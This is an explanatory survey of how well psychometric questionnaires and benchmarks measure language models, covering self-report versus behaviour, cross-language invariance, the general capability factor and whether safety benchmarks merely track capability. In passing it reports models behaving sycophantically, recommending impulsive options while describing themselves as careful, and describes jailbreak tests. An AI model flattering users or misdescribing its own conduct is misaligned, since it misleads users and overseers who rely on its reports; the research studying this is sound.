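Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, ranged from 0.930 to 0.974. Models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated between 0.965 and 0.994 with their scores from the last 15. Few benchmarks could match these figures. But the five-factor model reproduced the correlations among the 100 statements poorly. Its strict version scored 0.53 on a common index of fit, below the standard of 0.90 that Contreras had set in advance.

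### Self-description against conduct

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts. Three LLM judges rated every reply on the five traits, and a panel of 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Scale | Alpha | Correlation between runs | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation corrected for unreliability |
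| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.974 | 0.965 | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | 0.975 | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low average, since four of the five correlations stay low after correcting for it. Human and LLM ratings had an average correlation of 0.51, so there were real differences in conduct to detect.

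The failure on guardedness is the most informative, because people and LLM judges agreed best about which models were guarded (0.63), yet the models' own reports didn't match those ratings. A modest link remains possible. With only 25 models, the interval for the correlation between self-reports and ratings runs from −0.49 to 0.16, and on the four requests designed to bring out guardedness the correlation was 0.35, though from a median of only seven ratings per model. An earlier version of the analysis reported a positive correlation over all the requests because Contreras had scored some statements in the wrong direction. The high alpha didn't reveal the mistake because Contreras had calculated it from correctly scored answers.

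Verbosity had the strongest result, but its interval also includes zero (−0.18 to 0.70), and the corrected figure of 0.71 depends on a rough estimate of the raters' reliability. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The choice of rater can affect a validation. On the Responsiveness scale, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones, so someone who had used only LLM judges would have concluded that the scale worked fairly well. The judges and the models under test may share a trained idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would be a form of method variance. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.04) and would not be significant after correcting for the five scales tested.

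Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned 155 statements from human questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user wants advice, and compared 25 models' recommendations with the models' self-reports. Models often endorsed thinking before acting in their self-reports but recommended the impulsive option to users.

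### What the deference scale measures

The deference scale has the highest alpha of the five, but its name is the hardest to justify. All 26 statements count against deference, so a model gets a low score by agreeing with them. Most describe good conduct, such as matching the length of a reply to the question, encouraging users who are stuck and acknowledging errors directly. Every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. Contreras takes this to mean that all of them reject a deferential description of themselves, but the scale may instead measure how emphatically a model agrees with compliments. Some statements that plainly describe deference, such as following the user's approach despite believing another would work better, ended up on the responsiveness scale.

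On each of the other four scales, too, agreement always moves the score in the same direction. A model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated, and also by disagreeing that it treats instructions as a starting point. These statements are close to opposites, so a model describing itself coherently would usually agree with one and disagree with the other. The scale probably measures some acquiescence, a general readiness to agree with any statement. Contreras accepts that acquiescence may have inflated the alphas, but found gaps of at most 0.22 points between statements written in opposite directions. Acquiescence can't be the full explanation either, since a single readiness to agree would have produced one factor instead of five.

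The ratings of deference were also weak, with a reliability of 0.31, and the LLM judges agreed less about deference than about any other trait. The correlation of −0.10 is therefore poor evidence about whether a better questionnaire could predict deference. But there is still no evidence that this questionnaire's deference score measures deference.

### Why the reliability figures come so easily

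A long scale can have a high alpha even if its statements are only moderately related. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 19 statements with an average correlation of 0.45 give an alpha of 0.94, the same as the verbosity scale's. Near-duplicate statements raise alpha further. One verbosity statement is about giving more background than the user asked for, and another is about giving background the question doesn't need. A model that agrees with the first will almost certainly agree with the second, so the second raises alpha but tells us little more about verbosity.

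Contreras also kept statements because their scores rose and fell together across these 25 models, which in itself tends to raise alpha. The alphas barely changed when Contreras recalculated them from the last 15 runs, but those runs came from the same models. Leaving out all of a developer's models was a tougher check. Without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original dropped to 0.61, well below the 0.95 usually required to treat two factors as equivalent.

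The run-to-run correlations compare averages. Each of a model's two deference scores is the mean of 26 statements over 15 runs, or 390 answers, so most of the randomness cancels out. A single run would need a reliability of only about 0.65 to produce the observed figure:

15 × 0.65 / (1 + 14 × 0.65) = 0.965

A person who retakes a questionnaire weeks later may be in a different mood and has had new experiences, so a high retest correlation shows that the trait lasted through those changes. Contreras collected all 30 runs within about a week, with the same wording and no memory carried over, and a model's weights don't normally change between conversations. Repeating the questionnaire therefore barely tested whether the scores would last through changes.

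Models also tend to give the same answer when asked repeatedly. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 replies per scenario from each model at a temperature of 1. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, an average of more than 90% of a model's replies favoured the same option.

Changing the type of question affected the results far more than repeating it did. Contreras's statements and scenarios covered the same 12 candidate traits, but the two sets of model rankings had an average correlation of −0.07.

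### The same questionnaires in Chinese and English

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven human questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes. Each model answered the 157 items five times in Chinese and five times in English. In both languages, most models gave much the same answers each time. The two GPT-5.4 models had some of the highest retest correlations, while Kimi-K2's were lower but still substantial.

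These correlations are calculated across the items within one model, not across models. Nearly all the models agreed with kind statements and rejected cruel ones, so the answers of two different models could also correlate well. Two runs of one model were much more alike than runs of different models, which is better evidence that the differences between models are stable.

Switching to Chinese generally raised models' scores on loyalty, authority, purity, dominance and extraversion, and lowered their scores on fairness, agreeableness, emotional stability and moral disengagement (finding excuses for wrongdoing).

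Such shifts are hard to interpret without measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the construct in the same way in each setting. A simple model of an item is:

expected answer = intercept + loading × trait level

Scores in two languages are comparable only if the item's intercept and loading are the same in both. Suppose a loyalty item has a loading of 0.5, and a slightly milder Chinese translation raises its intercept from 3.0 to 3.4. A model with the same trait level will score 0.4 points higher in Chinese, and a researcher who assumes invariance will interpret that as a rise of 0.8 in loyalty. The model might put more weight on loyalty in Chinese, but the researcher can't tell that from the higher score alone.

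Missing answers are a second problem. Models gave no usable answer to 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese, even after up to five attempts. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Shao and colleagues averaged only the items a model answered, so its English and Chinese scores on a trait could come from different questions. They advise against assuming that translations are equivalent. A formal test of invariance would need far more than nine models, but researchers could check whether behaviour differs between the two languages in the same direction as the scores.

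Invariance can also fail between people and models. Contreras describes work by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard personality questionnaire to three language models in 2023. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers do. A score of 4 for extraversion may therefore not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

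### What stable profiles may still be good for

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes treating models as "psychometric subjects", whose regularities researchers can measure without deciding whether the models have minds. Defenders of these questionnaires therefore don't need to claim that models have human personalities.

In the bilingual data, a classifier trained on four runs could tell which of the nine models had produced a fifth with up to 84% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. It still reached 73% to 78% when Shao and colleagues trained it on one language and tested it on the other. The pattern of missing answers alone identified models with 67% to 78% accuracy. A profile like this could help an auditor notice that a provider has changed the model behind a service, but identifying a model does not show that its profile predicts its behaviour.

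A stronger defence of these questionnaires is that researchers have been asking about traits that are too broad. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while stated intentions about that behaviour correlate with it at about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards particular tasks. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), and checked whether each model's self-reports and behaviour changed together.

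When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between a model's answers and its behaviour was 0.40 on tasks testing risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. For broad personality traits, it was at most 0.07. However, the answers were still in the model's context when it did the task and may have influenced its behaviour. In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the one for honesty (here, how models state and revise their confidence) fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. With all the tasks pooled, the correlation stayed clearly positive for only two of the 11 models.

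A model's sycophantic behaviour in one type of session had a correlation of −0.02 with its behaviour in the other. This explains the sycophancy result, because there was no stable tendency for a questionnaire to predict. For honesty, the correlation was 0.45. But these results concern changes within a model, so they don't show that a questionnaire can rank different models by honesty.

Settling that would require testing more models, none of which were used to choose the statements. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would require about 50 models. The questions should concern specific behaviours, and researchers should observe those behaviours in separate conversations, with enough requests and human raters to make the ratings reliable. Researchers could get even stronger evidence by training a copy of a model to refuse more requests, without training how it describes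 itself, and checking whether its guardedness score rises.

### Validation when there is no right answer

Some questions, such as how much a household should pay for cleaner rivers, have no reference answer to check a model's answer against. Economists have the same problem when they ask people to value things that nobody sells. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) adapts the economists' methods, known as stated-preference research, to language models.

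| Concept | Question to ask about a model |
| --- | --- |
| Content validity | Does the task pose the question it claims to pose? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change when they should, in the right direction, and otherwise stay the same? |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts and formats lead to the same conclusion? |
| Criterion validity | Do the model's stated choices match its actions? |
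| Reliability | Are results stable across samples, reruns and versions? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the set-up reward telling users what they want to hear? |
| Consequentiality | Does behaviour change when the stakes appear real? |

Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy that would raise the household's taxes. They varied the tax, the improvement and the household's income. Nobody knows the correct value of the improvement, but support should fall as the tax rises, and a policy covering a whole region should be worth at least as much as one covering only the household's part of it.

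Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 draws of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000, so its advice was perfectly repeatable but useless as a valuation. When Alexander and Kling instead asked for the most the household should pay, the model's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household's income was higher in that version. The unanimous yes votes might reflect a bias towards "yes", which Alexander and Kling had not yet tested by swapping the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some scenarios, but in five of eight comparisons they valued the whole region less than the local area inside it.

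The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, but their valuations were about four and six times the average from a human survey. Neither set of valuations is known to be right. Coherent answers are necessary for a valid score but don't guarantee one, because a model could pass the tests by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income.

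Similar coherence tests could expose a poor personality questionnaire by checking, for example, whether a model's stated willingness to help falls as a request becomes more dangerous. Alexander and Kling could not settle criterion validity because their models never paid anything. But researchers studying guardedness can count how often a model refuses, so coherence tests are a useful addition to observing behaviour but a poor substitute for it.

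## The general factor behind capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks test what models can do, so they avoid the main weakness of self-description. Their problem is that most of them put models in much the same order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A methods note from Epoch AI gives the last two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

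Campbell and Fiske wanted tests of the same trait to correlate clearly more strongly than tests of different traits, but here the difference is only 0.11. A coding benchmark predicts the ranking on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as another mathematics benchmark does. So a correlation of 0.7 between a new metric and a capability benchmark is about what one would expect if the metric were another capability benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so their individual correlations are very imprecise, but the median of the 136 pairs is less noisy.

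### A large component and a faint second one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The largest ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). A model's score on this component is therefore close to its average over all the benchmarks.

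In a parallel analysis, the second component was about as large as random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. It had positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for tests of video and image understanding and the hardest mathematics. The analyst found the pattern hard to name until a colleague recognised it as "Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

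A borderline component needs other support, especially since Epoch AI filled in missing scores using models with similar results, which could exaggerate patterns already in the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they predicted each model's benchmark scores from a single measure of capability. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. But both analyses used Epoch AI's collection of scores, so they aren't independent.

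### One scale for models and benchmarks

The single measure that Ho and colleagues used became the Epoch Capabilities Index. It solves a practical problem, which is that few models have taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that each score depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope:

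expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The resulting capabilities can be compared even between two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it can't distinguish between models far above or below that level.

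The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but their index explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicted a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. The index had an R² of 0.85 for this measure, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Some models depart from the general pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with an index of 160 on mathematics but 155 overall.

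### Why the share of variance differs between studies

An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It used 27 tasks and a small sample of 29 models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum).

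Later studies mostly found one dominant dimension. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarises two more, by Ilić and Gignac (2024) and by Ruan and colleagues (2024).

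| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of largest dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA | 79% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | PCA | about 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |

Some of these differences come from the method. If k tests have an average correlation of r, the largest principal component must account for at least this share of the variance:

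(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component would have captured at least 58% of the variance. Their figure of 33% is lower because they rotated the factors. This standard step divides the shared variance among several factors to make each easier to interpret. Ilić and Gignac's tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so the first principal component would have captured at least 75% of the variance. Their factor analysis gave 66% because it leaves out variance specific to each test. With only five tests and the same average correlation, the first principal component would have captured at least 78%.

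The choice of models can matter even more. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance on each of 12 tests, and the remaining variance is uncorrelated between tests. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.80, and the largest component will explain 82% of the total variance. If another group of models is half as spread out in general ability, the variance from that ability is a quarter as large, while the remaining variance is unchanged. On the same tests, the correlation drops to 0.50 and the largest component's share to 54%.

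A dimension can also be missing altogether. As *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains, researchers can't detect a capability if no benchmark tests it or if the models hardly differ on it. This is probably why the language-modelling factor, which reflected how well a model predicts ordinary text, is missing from current leaderboard data. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions were worse at this (a correlation of −0.50). Nearly all the chatbots on current leaderboards have had such training, and they are rarely tested on text prediction. Similarly, a strong general factor among capability benchmarks is no evidence about honesty or sycophancy, because those benchmarks don't test them.

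### One ability, many investments or size

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them, so developers with enough money and data improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

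A new metric's correlation with capability should persist if it reflects a shared ability, but if it only reflects developers working on both at once, it could disappear as soon as a developer changes its priorities.

A third possibility is that the factor mainly reflects model size. Kearns examined this using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of its reasoning benchmark, BBH. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. An S-shaped curve based on the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size.

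Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + part not explained by size

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to the subtask

The transformation accounts for scores levelling off near 100% and near the guessing rate. Each of five capabilities has its own weight for size.

In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But when Kearns applied the transformation without any information about size, the result was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation itself broke up the dominant factor, so its disappearance doesn't show that the factor was really size. The model also allows its factors to correlate, so a general ability could still underlie them.

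Adding size to the transformed model improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity. One of them, AIC, fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Absolute fit got slightly worse, with one error measure rising from 0.062 to 0.068. The improvement in AIC is unsurprising, because larger AI models tend to score higher, and it doesn't mean that the factor reflects only size.

Kearns also tested the model's predictions. For each subtask, the model estimated capabilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the held-out subtask from the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a PCA-based method and 3.561 for model size alone. The advantage over PCA was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The much larger error for size alone is more informative because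 it shows that models of the same size differ in ways that carry over from one task to another.

Correlations between the subtasks support that interpretation. They averaged 0.64, and still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size from each subtask. Model size probably accounts for much of the general factor on this leaderboard, as Hardy and colleagues also found, but not all of it.

### Models from different years

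Putting old and new models in one sample makes almost any two tests look related. Suppose half the models date from 2023 and average 30% on each of two tests, and the other half date from 2025 and average 60%. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the gap between the years adds 225 (15²) to each test's within-year variance of 25, so the correlation between the tests becomes 225 / 250, or 0.90. Epoch AI points out that the time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), models so far apart that nearly any benchmark would rank them the same way.

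Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each of five benchmarks. The largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment with newer models, released up to July 2026. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor, and adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of common variance by 14.9 points, from 74.5%. Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported the test as failed.

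Zhu notes that this adjustment removes real differences in capability as well as noise, because later models really are better. It changes the question to whether models that are strong for their age on one benchmark are also strong for their age on others, and they usually are. The adjustment is especially useful for a safety metric, since newer models might be both more capable and more honest only because developers got better at training for each.

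Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On five benchmarks, its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer reasons that models within a period are too close in age for progress to explain the fall. But the earlier period was about twice as long, so progress could have raised its figure more. With only seven models in each period, the estimates are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.71 in a sample that size has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95.

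An even lower figure of 64% for later models rests on only four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer treats it as only descriptive. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any group large enough to test. Krakauer also describes a "rotation" of the factor when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, meaning that the benchmark weights changed. The rotation was 6.4 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.994, so the new weights were almost identical to the old ones.

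After taking out the general component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a trade-off between skills. Arithmetic alone would produce this negative average. If five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, what is left of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The positive correlations that remained, such as 0.59 between advanced mathematics and graduate science, are better evidence of separate skills.

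There is therefore little evidence that the general factor has weakened. But its strength clearly depends on the models and tests, so anyone comparing a new metric with general capability should estimate capability for the same models, using benchmarks that still distinguish between them.

### Testing what is left over

A metric's correlation with capability doesn't show whether it also measures something distinct. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with people. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the researchers conclude that their tests also measure distinct abilities. One version, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated only 0.09 with the standard average, though with ten models the 95% interval is −0.57 to 0.68. The puzzles correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another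 set of abstract puzzles, which is more encouraging, but that figure comes from only six models.

A better approach is to look at the remainder, the part of the new score that general capability doesn't predict. A researcher first estimates each model's capability without using the new metric. The researcher then runs the metric twice, with different items, prompts or judges, and fits a regression line to each run:

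expected score = intercept + slope × capability

The remainder is the actual score minus the expected one. If the metric also measures something else, a model that scored higher than expected in the first run should tend to do so again in the second.

In this invented example, five models take a test of "candour". In every run, the regression line gives an expected score of capability minus 80.

| Model | Capability | Expected score | Remainder, run 1 | Run 2 if the remainder is real | Run 2 if it is noise |
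| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 130 | 50 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| B | 135 | 55 | +4 | +3 | −2 |
| C | 140 | 60 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| D | 145 | 65 | −4 | −5 | −2 |
| E | 150 | 70 | +2 | +4 | +4 |

The candour score correlates 0.93 with capability in run 1, but it also measures some other difference between the models, as shown by the 0.86 correlation between the remainders from the two runs (fifth column). If the remainders were uncorrelated, as in the last column, the full scores from the two runs would still correlate 0.84, because both include capability. High test-retest reliability for the whole score is therefore no evidence that the metric adds anything beyond capability.

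If the capability estimate is nearly free of error, a researcher can calculate the remainder's reliability from two familiar figures, where r is the correlation between the new score and capability:

reliability of the remainder = (reliability of the score − r²) / (1 − r²)

If a metric has a reliability of 0.90 and correlates 0.80 with capability, the part of it that capability doesn't explain has a reliability of (0.90 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.72. If the metric's reliability were 0.70 instead, that part's reliability would be only 0.17, and most of it would be noise.

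Errors in the capability estimate can make the remainder look more meaningful than it is. If a metric measures only capability, and both it and the capability estimate have a reliability of 0.90, their correlation will be 0.90 and the remainder will have a reliability of 0.47. The remainder repeats because the same errors in the capability estimate affect both runs. One remedy is to estimate capability from a separate set of benchmarks for each run. If each set has a reliability of 0.90 and independent errors, the correlation between the remainders falls to about 0.05.

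Even a remainder that passes this check may just be a quirk of one test. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports results for 14 models on 950 metrics. A single component explained 80% of the variance. The typical remainder was 0.082, about three times the measurement error of 0.027, so much of it was real. But it consisted of many small components, with no second dimension of capability. To show that a remainder reflects candour, researchers would again need a second test that uses a different method, and the two remainders would have to agree.

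The remainder should also predict something outside the test. Suppose capability explains 40% of the variation in how often users catch models in a false statement, and the candour remainder correlates −0.30 with that rate. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with capability by construction, it explains another 0.30², or 9 percentage points, for a total of 49%. But with thirty models, the 95% interval around −0.30 runs from about −0.60 to 0.07. A study would need about 85 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. The researcher should also check the prediction on models not used to fit the regression.

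Prediction can reveal something that a factor analysis misses. Zhu studied four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. They formed no factor of their own. But when Zhu held out each one and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors gave better predictions than one general factor. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 on a scale where the total variance is 1, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain is small and reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

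Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the extra information wasn't specific to professional work. Similarly, what remains of a candour score after accounting for general capability could reflect something other than candour. If the test requires models to use tools, the remainder might favour Claude models because they are good at agentic tasks, and it would be repeatable and predict some outcomes for that reason. The regression should therefore include scores for agentic skill, and any other known ability the test depends on, alongside general capability.

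## Which safety benchmarks mostly track capability

If general capability explains everything stable in a safety score, a developer can raise that score just by training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of safety benchmarks for this problem. The title means presenting capability gains as progress on safety. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, but later audits of safety benchmarks still start from this study.

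### The method, step by step

Ren and colleagues began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. They then ran a PCA and kept the first component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. Its weights give each model a single number:

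capabilities score = sum of (benchmark weight × standardised benchmark score)

The capabilities scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. The last step was to run a safety benchmark on the same models and calculate the benchmark's capabilities correlation, which is the Spearman rank correlation between the models' scores on that benchmark and their capabilities scores.

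Safety benchmarks are scored here so that higher means safer. Jailbreak tests are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and the score is the share of attempts that fail. On tests of hazardous knowledge, the score falls as the model gets more questions right. A positive correlation between capability and safety scores therefore means that more capable models look safer, and a negative correlation means that they look more dangerous.

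Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, any two of their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, and American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two rival college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. Here are the main results for chat models. (The study prints them as percentages, so 0.822 appears there as 82.2%.)

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
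| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by an LLM judge | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.777 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to extract harmful help | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless play in text adventure games | −0.499 |
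| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, three parts | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −0.811 to −0.875 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.83 with the capabilities score, though MATH's was only 0.615. Their correlations were higher partly because the score was computed in part from their results. The safety benchmark ETHICS correlated about as strongly as their average, even though it wasn't used to compute the score.

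The most convincing results come from benchmarks with two versions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and disambiguated ones, where the text gives the answer. The disambiguated half correlates with capability at 0.768 and the ambiguous half at −0.373. Google DeepMind reported the disambiguated half as a safety result for one of its models, but that half mostly measures reading comprehension. AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos and misleading rewordings to ordinary language tasks. It correlates with capability at 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the original tasks, so the changes did not make it any less a measure of capability.

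TruthfulQA's correlation with capability depends heavily on the answer format. It fell from 0.812 to 0.328 when models wrote their own answers and an LLM judge marked them for truth. But a model can get a perfect truth score by declining to comment. When Ren and colleagues also required the answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.729.

### Calibration, measured two ways

Two formulas for the same property can give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

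Suppose a model gives a set of answers with confidence c, and a share a of them are right. Each right answer adds (1 − c)² and each wrong one adds c², so the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right, (a − c)², is the calibration error. The second, a(1 − a), is the refinement term, which doesn't contain the model's confidence and shrinks from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to zero at 100%. The root mean squared (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average calibration error, so it leaves out the refinement term.

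In this invented example, model A is perfectly calibrated, while model B is certain of everything and wrong a tenth of the time.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B has the better Brier score but the worse calibration. B already gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so greater overconfidence couldn't make its Brier score as bad as A's. B would have to be underconfident to score that badly, giving its answers only 51% confidence while still being right 90% of the time.

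Real models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, accuracy across the chat models correlated at 0.955 with the Brier score and at 0.201 with RMS calibration error (both reversed so that higher is better). Using the Brier score to rank different models is therefore a problem, and Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error instead. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when a researcher compares several techniques on one model, because accuracy then stays roughly the same.

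But RMS calibration error isn't always so distinct from accuracy. The correlation was 0.386 on medical exam questions. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it was 0.479, which is above the study's cut-off for "low", but it fell to −0.070 after Ren and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence to fit the data better. With so few models, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### How much 26 models can show

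To get a confidence interval for a correlation r, a statistician first converts it to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.40 and n = 26, z is 0.424 and the standard error is 0.209. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.015 to 0.832, which corresponds to correlations of 0.01 to 0.68. So a benchmark at the cut-off might be almost unrelated to capability, or as closely related to it as two typical capability benchmarks are to each other.

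Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent. Eight of the 26 are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, and most of the others also come from the same family as another model in the sample. If the 26 models provided only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.76.

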